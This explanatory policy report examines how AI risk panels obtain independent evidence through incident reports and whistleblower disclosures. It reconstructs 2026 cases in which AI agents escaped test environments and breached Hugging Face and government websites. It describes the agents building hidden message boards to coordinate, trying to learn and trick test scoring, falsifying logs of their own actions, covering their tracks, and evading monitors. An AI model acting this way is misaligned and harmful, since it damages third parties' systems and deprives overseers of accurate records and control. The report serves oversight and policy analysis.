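# Incident reports and whistleblower disclosures as independent evidence for AI risk panels

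## What AI risk panels do and whose information they use

An AI risk panel is a standing group of outside experts who assess dangers from artificial intelligence and advise or alert public authorities. Two started work in 2026, one attached to the European Union and one to the United Nations. The experts do not build the systems they assess, and much of what they know about the most capable ones comes from developers, the companies that train advanced AI models (the EU's AI Act says "provider"). Those companies have commercial reasons to describe their products favorably. Lawmakers have created two other routes for information to reach public authorities. Laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain serious incidents to a public office, and whistleblower laws protect some employees who disclose information their employer has withheld. Both routes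 are new, and the information normally reaches a public office before it reaches any panel.

### The two panels and the offices beside them

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, calls for the EU panel. The European Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, giving their own judgement and taking instructions from nobody. The Commission notes that most hold academic posts; the others come from independent research, civil society and organisations with links to the public sector. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The selection rules bar people with conflicts of interest involving AI companies, and each member publicly declares their interests and signs a confidentiality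 undertaking.

Their subject is general-purpose AI, the large models behind chatbots and software agents. They advise the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the developers of these models, on how to test models and which ones carry "systemic" (roughly, society-wide) risk. They can also send the Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that lets it use its investigative powers.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit than the EU panel but fewer powers. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. They too serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also sits on the EU panel. The panel must give governments an annual report on the opportunities,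 risks and impacts of non-military AI, and it can add thematic briefs on issues that worry its members. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel states that the panel is not a regulator and that its reports synthesise existing research. UN officials do not review or approve its findings. The powers the UN lists for the panel do not include demanding documents.

Under *Recital 163* of the EU's AI Act, the panel should be able to ask the Commission to require documents or information from a provider. The Commission issues the formal request for information, and the AI Office may turn the panel down. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, panel members contributed questions to the requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, as the Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every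 instance in which a model had breached containment. In practice, then, the panel can learn roughly as much about a company as the AI Office can, and the Office is not large. Before its full enforcement powers began in August 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, also receives incident reports, in the state where several leading developers have their headquarters. It runs a portal under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable ones), where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers also file summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models. Cal OES has no formal tie to either panel. Under the statute, officials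 may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), but that list does not include experts on a European or UN panel. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and panel members may first see some of this material there.

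### Why the evidence sits inside the companies

Outsiders can learn about a publicly sold model whether or not its developer cooperates, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists report on it. Kwon and Casper point out that this does not happen under internal deployment, when a company uses a model only within its own organisation. Information then gets out "only when companies choose to disclose".

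Those are often the models a panel would most like to know about. Developers use their strongest systems in-house before release. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was widely used internally during the later stages of its development. The in-house version can also be riskier than the eventual product, because it may run with fewer safeguards and have access that no customer would get, for instance to the company's own code or to the systems used to train the next model.

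Companies also keep their test results internal, along with logs (records of what a model did) and information about near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't). Outsiders can test a released model as often as their budget allows, but they can't rerun what an unreleased model did on the company's servers. Older industries have found ways to deal with this. Kwon and Casper mention that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to their regulator before and during testing.

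Outside evaluators can get more access when companies invite them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written-out reasoning. This was probably the best access any outsider had at the time. The companies could not veto the published result, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw without public notice and redact non-public facts about itself. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls, including decisions to leave out some unflattering claims that it thought were weakly supported and of little relevance.

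These limits applied to the UN panel's first thematic brief, from September 2026. It covered a group of AI agents that got past their restrictions in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Members drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research, according to the panel's page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Two of the three named sources on the event itself were therefore the companies involved.

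Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already raised the matter in July, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They observed that the panel warns readers about developers who assess their own safety, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and those around them for its own claims about AI capabilities. They argue that choosing independent panel members does not make the evidence independent. This criticism seems a little hard on the panel, since its mandate is to synthesise existing research and it cannot compel anyone to produce more. But it is difficult to argue with their narrower demand that a panel using such evidence should state where it came from and how the panel has corrected for that.

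### What a curated disclosure contains and leaves out

Most of what developers publish about their models is curated disclosure, information whose content, timing and wording the developer chooses. The standard example is the safety report released with a new model, known as a model card or system card. These reports can be substantial, and for many questions no better public source exists. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), OpenAI's report for GPT-5 covers attack exercises by several external organisations, biological risk assessments, cybersecurity stress tests and evaluations of deception. Anthropic's report for Claude 4.5 describes investigations of reward hacking, where a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task.

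Model and system cards often leave out information needed to assess safety. Across 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* found technical categories of information in more than 90 per cent, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards cover the model but omit the components around it, such as the controls that isolate it, the limits on its use and the rules for keeping logs. Anyone trying to judge whether a model could get out of a test environment would want these details. Even the results that are reported can be hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives the example of a report that says a model scores "above human average" without defining which humans it was compared with.

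Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Charnock and colleagues list trade secrets and the risk that detailed descriptions of safeguards would help someone get around them. They also list embarrassment, and add that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely. On balance they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold published claims against them. But regulators can only do this if someone discovers that a claim was false, which is hard when every later document also comes from the developer.

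The timing of a disclosure is easier to overlook than its content. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in late August that OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks before the breach. The public learned of them afterward, from OpenAI's report. Perhaps nobody outside the company could have made use of the information sooner, but only OpenAI was in a position to decide that.

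*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes a precedent from the energy industry. From the 1960s onwards, oil companies accurately modelled global warming while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Policymakers who had only the public statements would have had little way of knowing what the companies' own researchers had concluded. The report does not allege that AI developers have behaved this way. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, with measures such as whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation, because both can reveal more than developers themselves disclose.

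### Three questions to ask of any source

An incident report is an account of a particular harmful or dangerous event that someone files with a public office. The EU AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", while laws in California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident", and the definitions differ. An insider disclosure is information that a present or former employee, a contractor or an embedded evaluator passes outside the normal chain of command. That person is a whistleblower, at least when the information concerns wrongdoing or danger. Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish someone for a disclosure, but only if the disclosure is of a defined kind and made to a defined recipient. An engineer who is right about a danger can therefore still lose the protection by telling the wrong person.

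The independence of such evidence depends on who decides to send it, who writes it, and who can check it. Independence is separate from accuracy, since a developer's report may be entirely accurate and an employee's allegation mistaken. A panel can use these three factors to judge how much to infer from what a source includes and what it leaves out.

| Source | Who decides that it is sent | Who writes it | Who can check it |
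|---|---|---|---|
| A model's safety report | The developer | The developer | Outside testers, for the released model; for internal tests, only people the developer admits |
| A mandatory incident report | The law, as the developer applies it | The developer | The receiving office, if it can demand records |
| An employee's disclosure | The employee | The employee | Whoever can obtain the underlying documents |
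| A victim's announcement | The victim | The victim | The victim's own investigators, and outsiders it lets in |
| A finding from public traces | The finder | The finder | Anyone, while the traces last |

When a developer files a mandatory incident report, it supplies all the information in it. People misjudge this source more often than any other, because a report required by law sounds independent. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could truthfully write that a model under test reached an outside computer system on a given day, yet omit how long this went on, who noticed first and what warnings staff had seen beforehand. Kwon and Casper found nothing in the California or New York law that would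 let anyone verify such a description independently.

Even mandatory reporting leaves some discretion to the developer. The developer first judges whether an event meets the legal definition, and if it decides that the event does not, the office may never learn that the question arose. California's periodic risk summaries are due every three months or, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes, on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

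A compelled report is much more useful than a voluntary one. Authorities learn from it that something happened, and when, in cases where the company might have preferred silence. It also commits the developer to a version of events that an employee, a victim or a later investigation may contradict. Such a report can fairly be called partly independent, because the law requires the developer to disclose the event but the developer still writes the account. California's portal also accepts reports from members of the public, so some accounts filed there may come from someone other than the developer.

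The company neither writes nor sends an employee's disclosure, but the disclosure can be hard to check. One person usually sees only one part of an organisation and may have a grievance, and without documents a panel has only that person's word. Panels also cannot count on receiving disclosures. Kwon and Casper note that an insider has to recognise a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept a risk to their career that legal protection does not remove.

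Victims have their own logs, so they can provide valuable evidence about what reached their systems from outside. Hugging Face could describe what the agents did in its systems without OpenAI's permission. But it could not see what had happened inside OpenAI beforehand, and a company that has just been breached has its own reputation to protect. When a failure stays inside the developer's company, no outside victim can report it.

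Public traces, such as files that an agent leaves on an open website, are the easiest evidence to check, because a second researcher can repeat the work. Internal deployment leaves few of them. They are also easy to confuse with public repetition of a company's own account. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, looks like an outside finding. But its summary is labelled "AI generated", and the database works from news coverage, which for an event of this sort relies on what the companies have announced. A panel member who cited both the entry and OpenAI's own statement might be relying on OpenAI for both.

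## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Outsiders learned of the year's best-known AI incident from its victim, Hugging Face. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions and informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model was behind the attack, but its staff suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards removed or one that anyone can download. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents during an internal test of their hacking ability.

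The two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data. Fortune (2026) dates that contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison's blog post on a talk by OpenAI staff, dates it to 16 July. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and its investigators found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. The next day they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event. Hugging Face's announcement had been public for three days before the alert that prompted OpenAI to investigate its own systems, though OpenAI would probably have traced its agents' actions eventually.

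Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe OpenAI's short statement of 21 July as a voluntary summary. They list what it left out, including how long detection took, how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected, and whether it had seen anything similar before. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, had posted 13 points of his own. OpenAI answered the question about earlier incidents in two stages. In early August, its staff told the Black Hat security conference that agents had compromised some of the company's own systems before reaching Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI disclosed what employees had noticed at the time in a technical report and a blog post summarising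 it.

### What OpenAI noticed and when

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from environments OpenAI meant to keep closed. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

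A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents continued until the store failed under the load late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the store, and they took it offline. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board, and by 11 July they had access to Hugging Face's systems, 46 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

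In its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the delay to weak escalation. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written-out reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate about its own tool already knowing what had happened.

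The two documents came out on the same day but differ in wording and detail. The blog post concedes that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says "could have". The blog post's timeline also skips from 26 June to 4 July, so anyone relying on it would miss the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test run on. Journalists did find this in the longer technical report, and The Next Web covered it in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The missing entry complicates the company's explanation because some responders at OpenAI had identified the message board a week before the outage, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

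### The METR and Redwood investigation

On 29 July, five days after Fortune reported on Greenblatt's questions, he and two METR staff members agreed terms with OpenAI for an outside investigation that would let him pursue some of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under in unusual detail.

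The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to spend two, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied around $400,000 in computing credit for their analysis. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. From this they established that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In around 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

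Wijk and colleagues' account also differs from the companies' on motive. OpenAI said in its blog post that a primary motive was to look up solutions online, and Hugging Face's forensic team inferred that the agents had come to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would be scored so that they could trick the scorer. A panel that had only the companies' statements would have had little reason to doubt their simpler explanation.

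OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which is 18 days counting both ends. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The window opens a month after OpenAI's team noticed the irregular activity in May, and it closes six days before the alert of 19 July, although agents were still at work inside OpenAI's own network in between. The alert of 27 June does fall within it, but the agreed questions did not extend to how the company had responded. There were seven, all about the models, their instructions and their conduct, and the last (whether the design of the test contributed) came from OpenAI. The investigators agreed not to examine:

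- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security compromise went
- how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. That seems right, and the investigators would presumably agree, since they listed the exclusions themselves. They neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked it. The evidence for what OpenAI knew in May and June therefore comes from its own account, which the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate as its adviser. There is some reason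 to believe that account, because a company gains little by inventing warnings that it failed to act on, but this does not show whether there were other warnings.

This evidence is mixed when judged by the three questions in the previous section. The investigators wrote the report, but OpenAI decided what they could look at and could redact any non-public fact apart from the general scope and terms. The investigators say that no important redaction went unexplained, and they flag one, about how the main model was trained. They were short of time for so much material and relied heavily on AI agents to read it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

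### What outsiders found on the open web

The Hugging Face case prompted people to look for others. In late August, two researchers found that a swarm of agents had taken over a German-language wiki. Thousands of agents had used the site to trade answers on a timed test. The researchers shared their report first with Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. According to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, OpenAI had reportedly known about the swarm for weeks and chosen not to tell the public. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

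Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and stock phrases. He belongs to the online group Swarmchasers, which by 10 September had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where Fortune (2026) counted close to 30 agent edits between May and July. Reuters drew on six independent investigations for a later story, published in The Express Tribune as *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), and judged that the behaviour on these sites did not amount to hacking.

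The largest body of public evidence comes from Transluce, a research organisation. On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues released tens of thousands of records from a service that scans web addresses and publishes many of the results (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, 2026). They found agents trying to break into three public data providers in May and June: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of these agents seems to have been given a hacking task. They were looking up statistics and turned to hacking when ordinary methods failed.

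The dataset also places the start of the activity before May, when OpenAI's chronology begins. Cable and colleagues date the earliest clear activity to 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement figures tried one workaround after another. The link to later events is circumstantial but fairly good, because the same method appears in thousands of requests from mid-April, many for sources that the agents on the German wiki also sought, and both streams of activity dropped sharply on the same day. Cable and colleagues also found bursts of simpler lookups in November 2025, some for Thai government data and some for historical theme park statistics, but they rate this evidence as weaker and are less sure that the same agents were involved. The records run to 16 September, and Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported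 that agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that month. If those agents were OpenAI's, the problem continued after the company announced new controls in August.

Anyone can download the Transluce data and repeat the work, which is true of almost nothing else in this record. But the data cover only one service's public scans and don't include the agents' reasoning or the victims' logs. The Australian case shows how much such data can miss. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the hacking attempts had worked. On the day they published, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several Australian government websites, which the national broadcaster covered as the Medicare breach, after the country's public health insurance scheme. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reported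 that an agent had reached non-public government information. A week later, the security firm Asymmetric Security, after 48 hours of work using only public data, found that agents had got into staging environments, which are non-public test copies of websites. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, add that some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so public evidence cannot rule out access to sensitive data. The firm could not tell whether the agents had covered their tracks on purpose, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026).

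The US government case became public on 25 September. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several government websites in unexpected ways, and its chief executive spoke of an "extensive and ongoing review", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* that the sites belonged to the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. The same day, Transluce told the Department of Education about a failed hacking attempt on 17 June, amid more than 200,000 requests to one of its sites. The department replied that it had seen no impact on its services.

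*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 September, shows how much public traces can help identify a culprit. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of those matched the search terms for a single public benchmark question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states. The paper also reports failed attempts against Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, but does not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

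### What developers and a government tester announced

Outsiders had not noticed some of the incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped a closed test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six new incidents, by The New York Times's count. In one of OpenAI's published cases, models in training wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor that covered 20 per cent of the samples detected this six weeks later.

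Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September, all in hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The fourth surfaced only because a later review caught transcripts that the first scan had missed. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did, and they reached real systems. In the worst case, 15 outside machines installed a malicious software package that a model had published. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) traces how Anthropic's explanation changed. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, though its account of what they did had not changed.

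Meta has also publicised at least one case of a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, according to Mission Local, which gives no date or further detail.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July and published a report on 4 August. Willison (2026) reports in *Incident Report* that the institute's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 122 test runs, apparently without causing harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that the 19 actions came from ten of the runs. This detail is useful because no other report in the record gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

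### Who revealed what

Each row of the table is one first disclosure, which may cover several events. The delay runs from the first known day of the event to the first public account of it. A dash means there is no firm date to count from. The table omits an attack on RubyGems, a software package registry, between 5 May and 18 June because it has no firm disclosure date.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who revealed it first |
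|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | 5 days (OpenAI's role: 10) | Victim |
| OpenAI model that posted to GitHub | – | 20 July | – | Developer |
| Three Anthropic test incidents | – | 30 July | – | Developer |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25–28 July | 4 August | 10 days | Government tester |
| Compromise of OpenAI's own systems | From 12 May | 6 August | 86 days | Developer |
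| German-language wiki | 24 May–22 June | 4 September | 103 days | Outside researchers, through Reuters |
| More than ten further websites | May–July | 9 September | Up to about 4 months | Outside researchers and journalists |
| Fourth Anthropic test incident | – | 9 September | – | Developer |
| Meta | – | By mid-September | – | Developer |
| Six further OpenAI cases | – | 16 September | – | Developer |
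| University of New Mexico and Data USA | 25–28 May | 23 September | 121 days | Outside researchers |
| Australian government websites | 20–21 June | 23 September | 95 days | Victim |
| US government websites | 17 June (Education) | 25 September | 100 days | Developer |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 30 September | 125 days | Outside researchers |

Developers made seven of the 14 first disclosures, outside researchers or journalists made four, victims made two and a government tester made one. None came from a statutory report or from an employee acting without the company's approval (the Black Hat speakers presented OpenAI's own findings).

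Two of these classifications could easily go the other way. Transluce published its evidence on Australia on the day of the prime minister's announcement, and it contacted the Department of Education on the day that OpenAI disclosed the US cases. Crediting both to the researchers would give them six, as many as the developers. A victim may also announce an incident that someone else discovered. OpenAI has been notifying "dozens of third parties", as Lemieux and Abouzeid note, so some victims may be learning from OpenAI what happened on their own systems.

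The two zeros in the tally show only that neither incident reports nor whistleblower disclosures were visibly the first to bring any of these events to light. A California official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, so the law produced no report in that case. But companies file these reports in confidence, and one could exist for another incident without the public knowing. Employees may also have helped journalists who never mentioned them.

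The delays between event and disclosure are more informative than the counts. Eight can be calculated to the day. Two of these, for the breach that Hugging Face detected itself and the test that a public body ran and reported, are ten days or less, and the other six range from 86 to 125 days. For most of the developers' disclosures, the delay can't be calculated because the date of the event is missing. Every developer disclosure in the table also came after Hugging Face had gone public. But Anthropic had already revealed that an early version of its Mythos model broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than asked, so the timing doesn't show that the companies would otherwise have kept quiet.

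These are only the incidents that came to light, and nobody knows what share of the total they make up. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean nothing had happened there, and Meta's later disclosure confirmed this. Developers don't have a full count of their own incidents either. OpenAI says reviewing its logs of agent activity will take months, and warns that its published cases do not reflect how often models misbehave.

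Ten of the 14 rows concern OpenAI wholly or in part, including the UK tests, where Lemieux and Abouzeid attribute two of the 19 actions to an OpenAI model. OpenAI's agents may have caused more trouble than others, but the searches were also skewed towards finding them. Researchers took names, phrases and favourite websites from the wiki, searched for them, and found more of the same swarm. Another company's agents, with different habits, could have used the same sites without matching any of those searches.

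## Judging whether an event must be reported under the EU AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but it filed no formal report about RubyGems, the software registry that its agents targeted in May and June. Whether either choice was right depends on which of the AI Act's two reporting duties applies, whether the Act lists that kind of harm, whether the model caused it, and whether the Act covers unreleased models. Lawyers and the Commission disagree most about the last question.

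### Two duties on different timetables

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are either used in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement or form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that oversees products) in the member state where the incident happened. For some systems, the report goes to the AI Office instead.

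Article 55(1)(c) applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which almost certainly include the models behind this year's agent incidents. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must keep track of and document "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures, and report both "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that AI agents have no legal category of their own, so the rules for the underlying models and systems apply to them.

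According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) carries systemic risk. The Commission can also designate other models, including after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Developers may contest the classification, but the Commission decides.

The duty on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but in May 2026 lawmakers agreed to postpone some of them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had proposed new deadlines of December 2027 at the latest for sensitive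 uses and August 2028 at the latest for products. The package did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). So Article 73 probably has little practical effect at the moment, while Article 55 applies in full.

Article 73 also required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) for consultation on 26 September. Comments closed on 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Whether a final version exists is unclear, so readers should treat the text as a draft. It covers only high-risk systems, but its interpretation of "serious incident" has some wider relevance because both duties use the term.

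### Harm and cause

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its consequences. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, an incident or malfunction must lead "directly or indirectly" to at least one of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
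- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and it sets no threshold for serious property damage. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance would limit the fundamental rights category to infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale, such as those caused by discriminatory recruitment software. But Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* takes the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission wants broad reporting.

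The list does not mention a model escaping control, deceiving its developer or breaking into a computer, so such an event is reportable only if it causes one of the listed harms.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice seems to go further on hacking. The Code is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Commission has also stated in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

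Those guidelines are not binding, however, and under the Code's glossary the Act's own definitions prevail over any competing reading. A developer could argue that it need not report a break-in that causes none of the four harms. This would be risky, because the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and the developer might have to go to the EU's Court of Justice to get a different reading.

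Neither the Act nor the Code's reporting rules require a developer to report a near miss on its own. However, a full incident report should mention any near misses connected to the incident. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories to the Code also take near misses into account when they reassess a model's risks.

Causation is easier to establish than harm. An indirect link is enough, and the Code requires the developer to report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. But someone at the company has to suspect this first, and nobody at OpenAI had when Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident.

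### Models still in testing

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and at least one of the two models running them was unreleased. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes them from the Act's scope, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

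Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether this exemption still applies after a model escapes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

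The wording gives some support to both readings. Scannell can rely on an exemption that does not exclude accidents. The Commission can point to Article 55(1)(b), which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, and to the Code, which extends incident reporting to "the entire model lifecycle". Scannell's reading seems closer to the text for a model that nobody outside the company has ever used, but the Commission's fits the law's purpose better, since a victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale.

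Fischer and Presta describe another case that raises the problem. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. If the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, Google may not have had to report anything to the AI Office.

The law may treat internal use for real work differently from testing. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose engineers use such a model as a coding agent before its release might therefore have to report an incident that it could have kept private during testing.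 But the rule concerns the EU market, so it may not apply to engineers who use the model in California.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

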